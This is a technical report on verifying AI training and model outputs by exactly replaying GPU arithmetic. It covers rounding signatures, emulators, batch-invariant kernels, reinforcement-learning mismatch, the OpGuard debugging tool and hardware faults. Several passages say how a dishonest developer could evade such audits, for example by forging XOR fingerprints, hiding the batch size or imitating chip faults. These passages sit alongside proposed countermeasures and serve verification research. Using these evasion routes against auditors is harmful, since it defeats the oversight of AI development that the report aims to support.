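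The kernels took the most investigation. FlashAttention-2, a widely used attention kernel, processes the text in blocks and rescales its running totals after each one. NVIDIA's compiler had fused one of the rescaling multiplications with the addition after it, which the source code doesn't show. The order of addition in the normalization layers depends on the version of PyTorch, the framework that ran the model. For each GPU, Cankaya catalogued which kernel the cuBLAS library picks for which matrix shape.

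The program matched every intermediate value of a feed-forward block, the part of each layer that processes words one at a time, on the A100, L40, L40S and H100. It also matched all 71 million values from an attention block on an input of 4,000 tokens. Cankaya checked the complete 36-layer pass only on the A100 and found no differences. The evidence for the other GPUs comes from separate blocks, though a full pass is little more than these blocks in sequence.

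The one remaining failure was on an H100 with an input of 100 tokens, where 37.9 percent of the values in one matrix product were wrong. cuBLAS had used a kernel from a family that Cankaya had not yet decoded. Most such errors are only one or two units in the last place. Software can cause mismatches on this scale even when the chip stays the same. On one L40, two NVIDIA libraries disagreed on about 37 percent of the values in one product.

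### Rounding as a signature

The error-free prediction of tens of millions of values is strong evidence that the chip, the software and the shapes of the matrices mostly determine rounding differences. Cankaya's repeated runs also support this, since atomic additions were their only source of real randomness. A verifier can therefore use rounding to check a developer's claims. If a developer declares a certain GPU and software version and the bits don't match the emulator's output, either the declaration or the emulator is wrong. If they do match, the rounding pattern supports the claims about both the equipment and the result.

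How much a verifier can learn this way depends on the equipment available for the check. With the same type of GPU, or an exact emulator, any change that affects the arithmetic is visible. With a different GPU and no emulator, the ordinary difference between the chips hides the smaller effects. Cankaya compared the effect of several settings with the difference between an A100 and an H100, while the model was reading a prompt:

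| Setting changed | Size of the effect, relative to the difference between chips |
|---|---|
| Method of compressing the weights to 4 bits | 26.7 |
| Attention implementation | 10.5 |
| Number of prompts processed together | 1.08 |
| Number of GPUs sharing each layer | 0.90 |

A value near 1 means that the verifier can't tell the change from the effect of using another chip.

Some settings leave no trace even on identical hardware. According to *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature for AI governance*, one such setting is placing successive layers on different GPUs, which moves numbers around without changing any sum. The signature also can't identify an individual chip. In Cankaya's tests, the H100 and H200 gave identical results, as did two versions of the A100. The A40 differed from the A100, although both belong to the Ampere generation. Matching bits can therefore support a claim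 that a run used H100-type chips, but not how many there were or where they were located.

A developer could also deliberately weaken the signature by using kernels that give the same bits whatever the batch size, which would hide the batch size from a verifier who saw only the outputs. For treaty verification, Cankaya suggests that rules could require kernels that reveal such properties. A developer could also, in principle, use an emulator to produce the bits of a chip it had not used. This is feasible for a few outputs, but emulation is far too slow for a large training run.

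### What emulation cannot yet replay

The same slowness limits the verifier. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations, so Hawkeye, which needs 50 seconds, performs fewer than 3 billion operations per second. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so one step of an 8-billion-parameter model on a batch of 4 million tokens would take such a processor more than two years. The work can be divided among many processors. Badash and colleagues have not optimized their code, but they suggest a version that would run on GPUs with integer arithmetic.

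Checking a finished model's outputs takes much less computation than checking its training, because the verifier can pick individual conversations. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 sequences of typical length a day would take about three server processors, and checking 32,000 very long ones would take about 275. Emulation overhead would probably multiply both figures by at least ten. An auditor of training could also reduce the computation by checking only part of a step, but the developer would then have to record intermediate results as well as checkpoints.

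The tests leave out several operations. Hawkeye covers matrix multiplication, but Badash and colleagues have not yet built it into a working model. Cankaya's program covers the forward pass but not the backward pass or the communication that adds up gradients from many GPUs. Atomic additions are most likely to occur in the backward pass. FlashAttention-3, the successor to the kernel that Cankaya imitated, uses them in some of its code for Hopper GPUs unless the developer selects a deterministic option. Without that option, no emulator can recover the order of addition afterwards. Cankaya also hasn't emulated a mixture-of-experts model, the type most leading developers now use, in which each token passes through only some of the weights. From the code of one such model, Cankaya concluded that emulating it would need no new kinds of arithmetic.

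Nearly all of this work concerns NVIDIA chips. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* accurately models AMD's matrix cores up to the MI300 series, but leaves out the newer CDNA 4 generation because the researchers had no access to a CDNA 4 chip. Cankaya expects the same approach to work for a full forward pass on AMD chips, but has not tried it. Hawkeye does not cover Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium or Huawei's Ascend chips, and neither do Cankaya's program or the models by Xie and colleagues and the Leeds group. PyTorch's test can run on any accelerator that supports Triton, so it could be a starting point for some of these chips, but it measures only how many bits a chip keeps, not the order in which it adds or how it computes an exponential.

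## Controlled experiments on training and evaluation

Emulators cannot yet replay a full training step, so most evidence on how far two honest runs diverge comes from experiments in which researchers trained a model twice and changed only the hardware. Most of these experiments involve models with fewer than ten billion parameters.

### The same training on different chips

Srivastava and colleagues trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, on three types of NVIDIA GPU: the A40, the Titan XP and the RTX 2080 Ti. On each type they also fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights, on Shakespeare. Repeated runs on the same type of GPU gave identical weights, but the weights from different types diverged further as training went on.

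When only the order of the training data changed, two models' weights ended up 133 units apart on average, compared with 1.1 when the GPU changed. The distances between the models' outputs were 5.3 and 0.26, respectively. Developers usually treat data order as arbitrary, so by their standards the GPU's effect is small. In this experiment, a verifier who required the recorded data order could have set a limit on weight differences about a hundred times tighter than a verifier who also accepted a reshuffled dataset.

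Zhuang and colleagues studied in 2021 how software tools contribute to randomness in training. Srivastava and colleagues cite that work to support their statements that forcing a GPU to add in a fixed order makes it much slower and that randomness has side effects such as bias.

In a newer experiment comparing vendors, Rhyner and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base for 200 steps on AMD's MI350X and NVIDIA's GB200, with the same starting weights and the same batches. Each chip used its maker's own MXFP4 matrix multiplication. The losses differed from the first step. The median gap was 0.75 percent on educational web pages and 1.19 percent on computer code, and the largest gaps were 13 and 20 percent, respectively. Each gap was measured at a single step of only 4,096 tokens, so the largest ones are weak evidence of differences in the quality of the final models. But an auditor who compared losses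 step by step would have to accept very large gaps.

In another test they stayed on AMD chips and changed the parallelism layout every 40 steps, moving from one GPU to four, then two, then four, then two. The loss exactly matched that of an uninterrupted one-GPU run through step 40 and differed from then on, by 4.2 percent at one point. A single-GPU run that stopped and resumed at the same points stayed identical to the uninterrupted run, which rules out saving and loading checkpoints as the cause. The earlier result that MXFP4 changed 18 times as many predicted tokens as BF16 was measured before the first training step, so it shows the effect of the layout on one forward pass, not drift built up during training.

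At larger scale, the loss curves look closer. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) compares the training loss of Ling-flash-2.0 on NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs and on other GPUs. The model belongs to a series whose largest member has a trillion parameters. The difference in loss fluctuated around zero, and its mean was within one-thousandth of zero. This is reassuring for a developer who wants to move a run between chips, but it is weaker evidence that replay would work across chips, because positive and negative differences cancel in a mean.

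*Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) describes a similar check on finished models. Its researchers trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens, once on a Cerebras CS-2 (a machine built around a single wafer-sized chip) and once on an NVIDIA A100. The two models' scores on eight benchmarks differed by less than 0.5 percent of their value. Some of the A100 scores are odd, however. For example, OpenBookQA has 500 test questions, so one pass can give a score of 0.182 or 0.184 but not the reported 0.1823. The researchers may have averaged several passes.

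*Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026) compares a new training program with llm.c, an existing one, using the same GPT-2 weights and batch. The two losses differed by 0.000007 before training and by 0.00013 after ten steps, about 18 times as much. Two measurements can't show whether the growth is exponential, but they support the case for short replay segments.

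Hardware can also affect training by changing the training data. In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". *Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models* (2026) describes two students trained with every seed fixed, one from a teacher running on AMD chips and the other from the same teacher running on NVIDIA chips. The two students gave different answers from each other on 431 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, or about 3 percent if they took the full test of about 14,000 questions. An auditor who replays the student's training would therefore need the teacher's recorded outputs, or the same type of chip that produced them.

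### What has to stay fixed when a model runs

Experiments on finished models take less compute than training experiments, so researchers can change one setting at a time. Cankaya ran open models on rented NVIDIA GPUs, mostly with prompts of about 10,000 tokens, and compared internal values as well as output probabilities. To compare text generation under different settings, Cankaya fed every run the same tokens, so that one different word could not change the rest of the text.

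Cankaya found that repeated runs were bitwise identical, even without any deterministic mode switched on, when the GPU model, software versions, number format, kernel variant, number of GPUs sharing each layer and batch size all stayed the same. Minor firmware differences had no effect, but major updates to NVIDIA's kernel libraries shifted the model's activations by 1 to 5 percent. The effect of a small version change depends on whether it includes new kernels for the GPU in use. An update from CUDA 12.8 to 12.9 left results on the A100 unchanged.

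Cankaya found true randomness only in particular kernels, where it came from atomic additions. The tests used Qwen3-8B with its weights quantized to integers. One quantization method gave repeatable results. With another, GPTQ, repeatability depended on which kernel unpacked the weights. The marlin kernel gave identical bits on every run, while exllama, which used atomic additions, gave different probabilities on repeated runs. A record that names only the model and the quantization method would therefore omit the kernel, which determines whether an exact replay is possible.

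### Batch size

An operator who repeats a prompt on a private machine can keep all these settings fixed, but a customer of an online service can't control the batch size, because the service groups incoming prompts into batches whose size depends on how many other people are using it. Thinking Machines identifies this variation in batch size as the main reason such services give different answers to the same prompt, even when the model always picks the most probable token.

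GPUs divide the output of a matrix multiplication into tiles, and usually one core does all the additions for a tile. A small batch produces few tiles and leaves cores idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and combine the partial results, which changes the order of addition. In an example by Thinking Machines, multiplying one row by a matrix gave results that differed by up to 1,669 from those for the same row in a batch of 2,048. The difference is large because the example uses values of up to 1,000 in sums of 4,096 products, but it is less than a millionth of the sum of the products' absolute values. Repeating either calculation in the same way gives the same bits every time.

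The remedy is to use batch-invariant kernels, which add up each prompt's numbers in the same order however many other prompts share the batch. For a small batch, this means leaving some cores idle or always splitting the sums in the same way. This slows the model down, by 61.5 percent in Thinking Machines' version, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*. LMSYS reduced the slowdown to about 34 percent in SGLang, a program for running language models. In one of its tests on Qwen3-8B, 50 trials with ordinary kernels produced up to 18 different outputs, while the batch-invariant kernels produced one.

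The deterministic mode of a training framework doesn't solve this problem. Rhyner and colleagues had Qwen3-8B answer 32 general-knowledge questions on AMD chips, first one at a time and then in batches of four. With deterministic BF16 kernels, batching alone changed 3 of the 32 answers, and batching combined with splitting each layer across four GPUs changed 7. With ordinary MXFP4 kernels, batching alone changed 1 answer and the combination changed all 32. Repeating a run without changes gave identical results in every setup.

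Cankaya found that the effect of batch size depends on the length of the text. When the model was processing a prompt, different batch sizes gave identical results above about 4,000 tokens, apparently because the software then used the same kernels for every batch size. When the model was generating text, neighbouring batch sizes such as 4 and 5 sometimes gave identical results, but less often as the text grew longer. The content of the other prompts in the batch never affected the results. An operator that wants its outputs to be checkable therefore needs to log one extra whole number per forward pass, the batch size, but doesn't have to reveal what other customers wrote.

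It is less clear whether larger batches make results more variable. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) ran each test prompt 50 times alongside randomly chosen MMLU questions, on three NVIDIA GPUs and Huawei's Ascend 910. The variation in token probabilities grew with batch size and was almost the same on all four chips. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, found more variation with smaller batches. The experiments measured different things, and neither gives an auditor a general rule. Fu and colleagues kept the batch size and GPU fixed and changed the other prompts, which probably changed the lengths of the texts in the batch, while Yuan and colleagues compared different numbers of GPUs at each batch size.

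### From a rounding difference to a different answer

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Under greedy decoding, it always picks the token with the highest score. A rounding difference changes the choice only if it is larger than the gap between the top two scores. After such a change, the two runs continue different texts and may never converge again.

Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured how much changing the GPU shifts the gap between the top two tokens, and how often that gap is small. They ran three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on an A100, an L40S and an H100, using four sets of maths and science problems. In BF16, the typical shift was 0.063 nats (the unit of logits and of the usual training loss). About 1 percent of tokens had a gap below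 0.1 nats. In that range, the share of tokens with a gap below a given size is roughly proportional to that size, so about 0.63 percent have a gap smaller than the typical shift. Half of the shifts widen the gap, so the chosen token changes about 0.3 percent of the time. By the formula used for random checks of training steps, two answers then have about a 26 percent chance of differing somewhere if they are 100 tokens long, and 95 percent if they are 1,000. Cooper and colleagues used the full range of measured shifts, and their predictions were typically within a factor of about 1.5 of the observed rates. Depending on the model and the test, between 31 and 100 percent of problems produced different text on at least two of the three GPUs. Reasoning models, which write thousands of tokens before they answer, almost always diverge.

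More precise arithmetic makes differences in generated text rarer. Yuan and colleagues developed LayerCast, which stores weights in BF16 but calculates in FP32. In tests by Cooper and colleagues, it reduced the share of problems with different text to at most 0.51 percent. A tenfold gain in precision reduces the number of changed tokens only tenfold, and no finite precision guarantees that none will change. When Cooper and colleagues also fixed the order of addition in the linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic, only one problem on one test still gave different text. They traced it to an attention kernel on the H100 whose order of addition they had not fixed.

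These results come from NVIDIA chips, and higher precision seems to help less when comparing chips from different vendors. For a dense model, which uses all of its weights for every token, *Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models* found that switching to FP32 reduced the difference in logits between AMD and NVIDIA by only 43 percent and tripled the running time. For mixture-of-experts models, FP32 brought the probabilities closer together but increased the difference in logits and changed which experts the models used.

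Auditors can also mistake other differences for hardware effects. Cooper and colleagues noticed that the standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date. When a series of tests ran past midnight, the model received different prompts, and for up to 37.6 percent of problems, different GPUs produced different text where their outputs would otherwise have matched. A useful record must therefore include the exact input tokens, not just the question.

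### How far benchmark scores move

Different outputs can get the same score, because two lines of reasoning can lead to the same answer. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in 12 setups, combining two GPU types (L40S and A100), two GPU counts (two and four) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). The models always chose the most probable token, so in exact arithmetic each model's 12 scores would have been equal.

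The most striking result was for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. Its score had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the setups. The paper's summary describes this as "up to 9% variation", but the gap between the best and worst setups must be larger than one standard deviation. The standard deviation of its answer length on a given problem averaged about 9,200 tokens. For the two models that don't reason at length, the standard deviation was less than 2 points for scores and about 120 to 210 tokens for answer length.

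The 9-point figure is partly due to the small size of the test, in which each of the 30 AIME problems is worth 3.3 points. If a model had an independent 50 percent chance of solving each problem, its score would have a standard deviation of 9.1 points. So for a reasoning model, changing the hardware can act much like drawing its answers again at random, and a single greedy run gives only one such draw even though it looks deterministic.

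Averaging several answers to each problem works much better. Yuan and colleagues also sampled tokens at random according to the models' probabilities, while varying the number of GPUs and the batch size. With 64 answers per AIME problem, the standard deviation between setups was below 0.9 points for every model in BF16. Chance alone could produce up to 1.1 points with that many answers, so the experiment gives no sign that the hardware changed the models' capabilities.

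An auditor can use these figures to estimate roughly how large a score difference must be to be meaningful. If scores have a standard deviation of s across setups, two scores will differ by less than about 2.8 × s in 95 percent of honest comparisons. The table applies this rule to the least stable of the four models.

| Test | How the model answered | Standard deviation between setups, in points | Difference that would be meaningful, in points |
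|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Once, greedy, BF16 | 9.2 | More than 25 |
| AIME 2024 | 16 random answers per problem, BF16 | 1.7 | More than 4.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 64 random answers per problem, BF16 | 0.9 | More than 2.4 |
| MATH500 | Once, greedy, BF16 | 1.6 | More than 4.4 |
| MATH500 | 4 random answers per problem, BF16 | 0.6 | More than 1.7 |
| MATH500 | Once, greedy, FP32 | 0.2 | More than 0.6 |

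The limits are approximate, since each standard deviation comes from only 6 or 12 setups. They apply when both parties run the same weights. If the auditor has retrained the model, the limits also need to cover differences between training runs.

Changing only the number of GPUs can change a model's benchmark score. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, ran Qwen3-8B on one, two, four and eight GPUs, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 varied by more than 4 percent. Batch-invariant kernels don't prevent this, because they fix the order of addition within a GPU but not between GPUs.

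Results from large evaluations vary less across hardware. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) compares runs of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on two GPUs with the same architecture, an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000. About 58 percent of the outputs in the main tests contained different tokens between the two GPUs, but no accuracy figure changed by more than one percentage point, and all nine conclusions that the researchers checked stayed the same.

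An auditor can avoid most of the instability by having the model score fixed text instead of generating its own. Each token still adds a small error, but the error can't change which tokens come next. In the comparison between llm.c and the new training program, both gave OpenAI's released GPT-2 the same score of 0.2955 on 10,042 multiple-choice items. Loss on fixed text can reveal smaller differences. *Pretraining Transformers with Quantized Softmax in Attention* (2026) reports that the average loss of one checkpoint differed by up to about 0.0005 nats between an RTX 3090 and an RTX 5090, which also ran different versions of PyTorch. In one comparison, the difference between two methods changed sign between the GPUs. The researchers therefore interpret differences of about 0.001 nats only when both measurements come from the same setup.

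None of these limits would help much in detecting a small change that a developer made to the training. Two models can have the same benchmark score after training on different data, so a matching score is weak evidence for a claim about how a model was trained. A score outside the limits is more informative, because ordinary hardware differences probably can't explain it.

### Why reinforcement learning is harder to replay

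In ordinary pretraining, the developer can fix all the batches before the run begins. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a program or another model gives them rewards, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. The training data therefore depends on the current weights. If rounding changes one token, the rest of the answer may change, which may then change the reward, the weight update and every later answer.

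Developers also tend to use separate programs for the two halves of the job. An inference engine such as vLLM writes the answers quickly, often with each layer spread over several GPUs. A training engine then calculates how probable each answer was and how to change the weights. In a simple version of the method, the update is

θ ← θ + μ × R(a) × ∇ log π(a, θ)

θ stands for the weights, μ for the learning rate, a for the answer and R(a) for its reward. π(a, θ) is the probability that the model gives that answer, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. The method assumes that the answer was a random draw from the same π that appears in the formula. But the inference engine's rounding gives slightly different probabilities from the training engine's, even though both have the same weights. Engineers call this "off-policy" training, because the model learns from answers that a slightly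 different model wrote.

Zhang and colleagues explain how the number of GPUs contributes to the mismatch. Some layers divide the output among GPUs, so each GPU calculates complete sums and the number of GPUs doesn't affect the result. Other layers divide the sums themselves, and the GPUs then add their partial results. An inference engine may split a sum across eight GPUs while the training engine calculates it on one. The problem is worse for mixture-of-experts models, in which a tiny difference can send a token to different experts. According to Zhang and colleagues, the mismatch can destabilise training or even make it collapse.

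For an audit, the developer could record all the answers, and the verifier could replay the weight updates as in ordinary training. This wouldn't show that the model had written those answers, because the developer could have inserted text from another model or from a person. To rule that out exactly, the verifier has to generate the answers again, which requires the random seeds, batch sizes and layout of both the inference engine and the training engine.

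### Reinforcement learning runs with matching bits

Several teams have shown that these differences are avoidable, at least on a small scale. LMSYS and the developers of slime, a reinforcement learning framework, trained Qwen3-8B twice and got identical curves. They generated answers with batch-invariant kernels and replaced random token sampling with a method that depends only on the probabilities and a recorded seed. For training, they turned on deterministic modes and replaced FlashAttention-3 with FlashAttention-2 to make the backward pass repeatable.

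Identical curves show that the whole process is deterministic from run to run, but the two engines could still calculate different probabilities if both runs contain the same mismatch. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes a run that removed this mismatch. Engineers checked every kernel in the forward passes of vLLM and the training program TorchTitan, made them match bit for bit, and trained Qwen3-1.7B on school-level maths problems. The measured difference between the two engines' probabilities was exactly zero throughout. Over 100 steps, the model reached a higher reward in fewer steps than in a comparison run with different kernels. The matching run took 2.4 times as long, and it alternated between generating text and training on a single machine, which is uncommon in large runs.

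Zhang and colleagues extended exact agreement to different numbers of GPUs. Their kernels add partial results in pairs, following a fixed binary tree, so the order of additions is the same whether one GPU does them all or eight GPUs each supply one part. With these kernels, vLLM running on several GPUs gave probabilities identical to those from a training engine that keeps each sum on one GPU.

Developers have their own reason to adopt such methods, because the mismatch can make training worse. Auditors would benefit too, but these runs used dense models of modest size, and LMSYS had not yet extended its method to mixture-of-experts models. The tree also fixes only the order of addition, so a verifier using another vendor's chip could still get different results.

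## Reports from large training runs and deployed models

Since at least 2022, developers of large models have built training systems that can repeat parts of a run bit for bit, mainly to find bugs. Google designed the training of PaLM, its 540-billion-parameter language model, so that engineers could restart from any checkpoint and get exactly the same results. According to *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), this took tight control of the hardware and all the software, which few other developers have. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide to the company's training software, recommends bit-identical runs for debugging and for checking that a faster version of a program still computes the same thing. An outside auditor with the same chips and software could use these features, though neither company built them for that purpose.

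### Comparing two runs to find a bug

ByteDance was training a model for text and images on about a thousand GPUs when, after more than 3,000 steps, a spike in the size of the gradients set off an alarm. Its engineers spent five days rerunning the job with different settings and made no progress. The cause was a seven-year-old bug in the PyTorch kernel that computes gradients for the embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers. The bug was a race condition, meaning that the result depended on which of several threads finished first, and it corrupted a few rows of the table when certain rare patterns of tokens came up. The loss was the same as in a correct run at step 3,080 and differed by only 0.00001 at step 3,081.

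Zhou and colleagues built OpGuard to find such bugs by comparing a suspect run with a reference run. The program first runs both for a few steps to find operations they share, such as an attention block. During the comparison, it records a short fingerprint of the numbers that enter and leave each operation. Afterwards, it lines up the two logs and looks for the first operation where the fingerprints differ. The engineers estimated that finding the embedding bug with OpGuard would have taken about 15 minutes.

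The fingerprint is an XOR of all the numbers, which records whether each bit position contains an odd or even count of ones. It doesn't depend on the order of the numbers, so it stays the same when engineers divide a tensor (an array of numbers) among more chips. It is also very cheap compared with saving the tensors themselves:

| What OpGuard or an alternative records | Running time, relative to ordinary training |
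|---|---|
| Fingerprints of some data that machines exchange | 1.00 to 1.01 |
| Fingerprints of most operations | 1.25 to 1.45 |
| Fingerprints of every operation | 1.8 to 1.95 |
| Every tensor in full | About 3,000 |

An auditor could use a similar log to find the exact operation where a replay diverges from the record. But a cheating developer could easily construct different tensors with the same XOR, so the auditor would need a cryptographic hash, which would probably take longer to compute.

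The comparison works only if both runs use the same seeds, batches, kernel settings and order of addition between GPUs. OpGuard deliberately does not control thread timing, and Zhou and colleagues count any change in the bits caused by timing as a bug. By their standard, a kernel with atomic additions is defective even if its results are accurate enough for training. On a new model or type of chip, engineers typically find 2 to 10 harmless differences, such as unused padding in a tensor, and tell the program to ignore them. An exact audit would need a similar list of exceptions, which both parties should agree on before the run.

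ByteDance's engineers used OpGuard on 20 difficult failures, and each time it led them to the faulty operation or one close to it. TTrace, the debugging tool by Jiang and colleagues that accepts small numerical differences, flagged 11 of the 20. It missed bugs that corrupted only a few numbers, because their effects were smaller than the rounding differences it allows. The test may favour OpGuard, since OpGuard's developers ran it and had to adapt TTrace for most of the cases. Still, an audit that allowed for rounding differences would also miss effects that small.

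Zhou and colleagues also matched runs that used different training frameworks or different versions of the code. They say that teams also use OpGuard to check new types of chip, but the nine pairs of runs in their test of the matching method were either repeats or differed in settings, library versions or frameworks. The test is therefore weak evidence that chips from different vendors would give matching bits.

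### Chips that return wrong numbers

Chips sometimes get a calculation wrong without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. In one of ByteDance's cases, a single wrong bit sent a token to the wrong group of experts in a mixture-of-experts model, and the program failed about 30 operations later with a tensor shape error. Engineers had spent 14 days on the problem without OpGuard. With it they needed about half an hour, mostly to stress-test the suspect operation and confirm that the hardware was at fault.

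OpGuard can also run throughout a training job to look for such faults. It has found 21 faulty machines at ByteDance, all of which had passed the chipmakers' health checks before training. Zhou and colleagues don't report how many machines they monitored, so the failure rate is unknown. If they monitored 10,000, about one in 480 was faulty, and a run on 1,024 such machines would have an 88 percent chance of including at least one faulty one. If they monitored 100,000, the chance would be 19 percent. A rate measured at one company might not hold at another, and it would leave out any faults that OpGuard missed.

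An honest developer can fail an exact check because of a faulty chip. Suppose a chip corrupts one number at step 5,000. The next checkpoint then contains the error, and a verifier who replays that step on healthy chips gets a different hash. Later segments still match, because the verifier starts them from the recorded weights, which include the error. A one-off fault makes only one segment fail, but a machine that keeps making errors can make many fail. If faults corrupted one step in 1,000, a verifier who checked 300 random steps would have a 26 percent chance of checking at least one corrupted step.

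A verifier using its own hardware is unlikely to reproduce the fault, because it would not have the faulty machine. ByteDance once saw silent data corruption in a run on 1,024 machines and tried to repeat it on 512, but the faulty machine was not among them and the error did not appear.

Repeating the disputed step on several other machines would at least show whether the record is wrong. Cankaya found that separate cards of the same GPU model gave identical outputs, even when different cloud companies hosted them, so healthy machines with the same software should agree. To find out why the record is wrong, a protocol could require the developer to commit to a hash of each operation's output on each machine. After a chip fault, the first mismatch would be in one operation on one machine, and all later differences would follow from it. If the developer had trained on undeclared data, the replay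 would differ from the start of the step. If the developer had swapped in other weights, no recorded operation would produce them. The verifier could then stress-test the suspect machine, although a rare fault may not happen again.

A developer could still imitate a fault by changing the output of one operation. To limit this, the protocol could accept only a small number of faults, and only those the developer reported before the verifier chose which steps to check. A stricter protocol would make the developer retrain from the last good checkpoint, whatever caused the error. That could be very expensive if the error was found late in a run, so developers would have a strong reason to look for faults as they train. OpGuard's continuous check adds at most about 1 percent to the running time.

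### Deterministic training and its reported cost

Developers who can't control their hardware and software as closely as Google did for PaLM can use the deterministic modes in general training software. In October 2026 NVIDIA described such a mode for Megatron Core, its library for training large models on many GPUs. Rhyner and colleagues cite a slowdown of 2 percent for training in FP8 and FP4. Rerunning the same setup in this mode gives bit-identical results, but they do not say that the results stay the same if the batch size, parallelism layout or hardware changes. An auditor would therefore need the same type of GPU, and either as many GPUs as the developer used or software that reproduces the original layout on fewer.

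Megatron's deterministic mode also depends on other parts of the software. vLLM's *Reproducibility*, a guide to repeatable reinforcement learning, tells users to remove FlashAttention-3, forbid nondeterministic algorithms in another NVIDIA library and fix the method GPUs use to combine their sums. A record of the run should include all of these settings. PyTorch guarantees the results of its own deterministic mode only within one release on one platform, as Yang and colleagues point out. An audit several years after training may therefore need a preserved copy of the original software and chips that can still run it.

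The Chinese company DeepSeek made the training software for its V4 models deterministic and batch-invariant from end to end, according to Yang and colleagues. DeepSeek wrote its own kernels for this and reported that NVIDIA's cuBLAS library can't give batch-invariant results. Its software also follows the IEEE 754 rounding rules by default, and engineers have to explicitly enable faster approximations. Cankaya writes that DeepSeek claims the kernels add minimal overhead overall and negligible overhead when generating text. LMSYS measured a much larger slowdown, about 34 percent, for batch-invariant kernels in SGLang. DeepSeek designed its kernels and models together, which may explain part of the difference, but the two results can't be compared fairly because they come from different models and hardware.

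These figures come from companies that chose what to test and what to publish. They show that a skilled team can make training repeatable with little overhead on a system it has tuned for the purpose. But a company whose deterministic mode was slow or unreliable would have little reason to write about it, so the published figures can't establish the typical overhead. They also don't show how many large developers use such modes for their most important runs.

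Outsiders can at least test the software that is public. *Vosti* (2026), a paper on a formally verified inference engine, compares the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang on one NVIDIA H200. The researchers ran each mode with two attention kernels and compared every bit of the logits. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four setups produced matching logits in all the tests. The fourth, SGLang with Triton attention kernels, gave the same results for different batch sizes, but only 3 of 384 pairs matched when the researchers compared processing a text all at once with processing it token by token. With a second model, Gemma 3 4B, all four setups had some mismatches. An auditor should therefore test a deterministic mode on the model and type of task in question before treating a mismatch as evidence against a developer.

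### Moving a run to other chips

Large training runs often change hardware partway through because chips fail or cheaper ones become available. The open research project Marin trained a 32-billion-parameter model on two generations of Google's TPUs, moving from v5p to v4 chips for much of the run. Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that the project's software restarts training deterministically. A verifier would still need to know which chips ran each part of the training.

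*Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers at Google repeated the whole first stage of Olmo 3 7B's training on TPUs. The Allen Institute for AI had trained the original on GPUs and published its data, code and logs. The engineers started from the same initial weights and trained for 1.41 million steps on about 5.9 trillion tokens. They aimed to match measured properties such as the loss. They could not match the original exactly, since even before training the two versions chose the same most probable next token only 98.75 percent of the time. The new loss curve still followed the original closely and ended at the same level.

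The Google team had also changed two parts of the recipe, using a simpler learning rate schedule and the publicly released mix of data, and the loss curves still matched. An auditor therefore couldn't have used the loss curve to tell which recipe the developer followed. In another part of the project, a bug in the data loader caused the model to memorise text, which made the TPU run look better than the original. The engineers discovered this only by testing the model on text they had kept out of training.

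Restarts on the TPUs reproduced the original run much more closely. When a machine failed during the second stage, the team went back to a checkpoint and retrained 127 steps, and the logged loss differed by 0.000 each time. The restart was probably exact, but three decimals are too few to prove it. ByteDance's embedding bug, for example, first changed the loss by 0.00001, which would also have appeared as 0.000.

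### One model on three kinds of chip

After training, a company may run the same weights on several kinds of chip. Anthropic serves its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA GPUs and Google TPUs. In August and early September 2025, three bugs made some of Claude's answers worse, as InfoQ (2025) reported from the company's account:

- A routing error to do with the context window, the amount of text that a model can take in at once, affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour.
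- A wrong setting on TPU servers corrupted some of the text that Claude generated. It affected two Opus models for about three days and Sonnet 4 for about eight.
- A bug in the TPU compiler disrupted a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable next tokens. It affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

User complaints alerted Anthropic to the problems. The company had traced all three causes by 12 September, according to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). Tracing them took time because the bugs overlapped and "produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates", in Anthropic's words. The compiler bug had been present for some time but caused trouble only after Anthropic deployed new code for choosing tokens on 25 August. Engineers withdrew that code for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Claude Opus 3 eight days later, after noticing that users'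 reports about Opus 3 fitted the same bug. They couldn't reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but withdrew the code there as a precaution. Anthropic then switched to an exact method with higher precision.

The weights did not cause any of these problems, so a verifier who compared hashes of the weights would have found nothing wrong. Comparing Claude's answers with a replay on GPUs could have revealed the two TPU bugs, but the verifier would have needed to know which requests had gone to TPUs. Anthropic denied that it ever lowers quality because of high demand, in a passage quoted by the software developer Willison (2025). Customers who saw worse answers had no way to check this, since a bug on one kind of chip can look much like a switch to a cheaper model.

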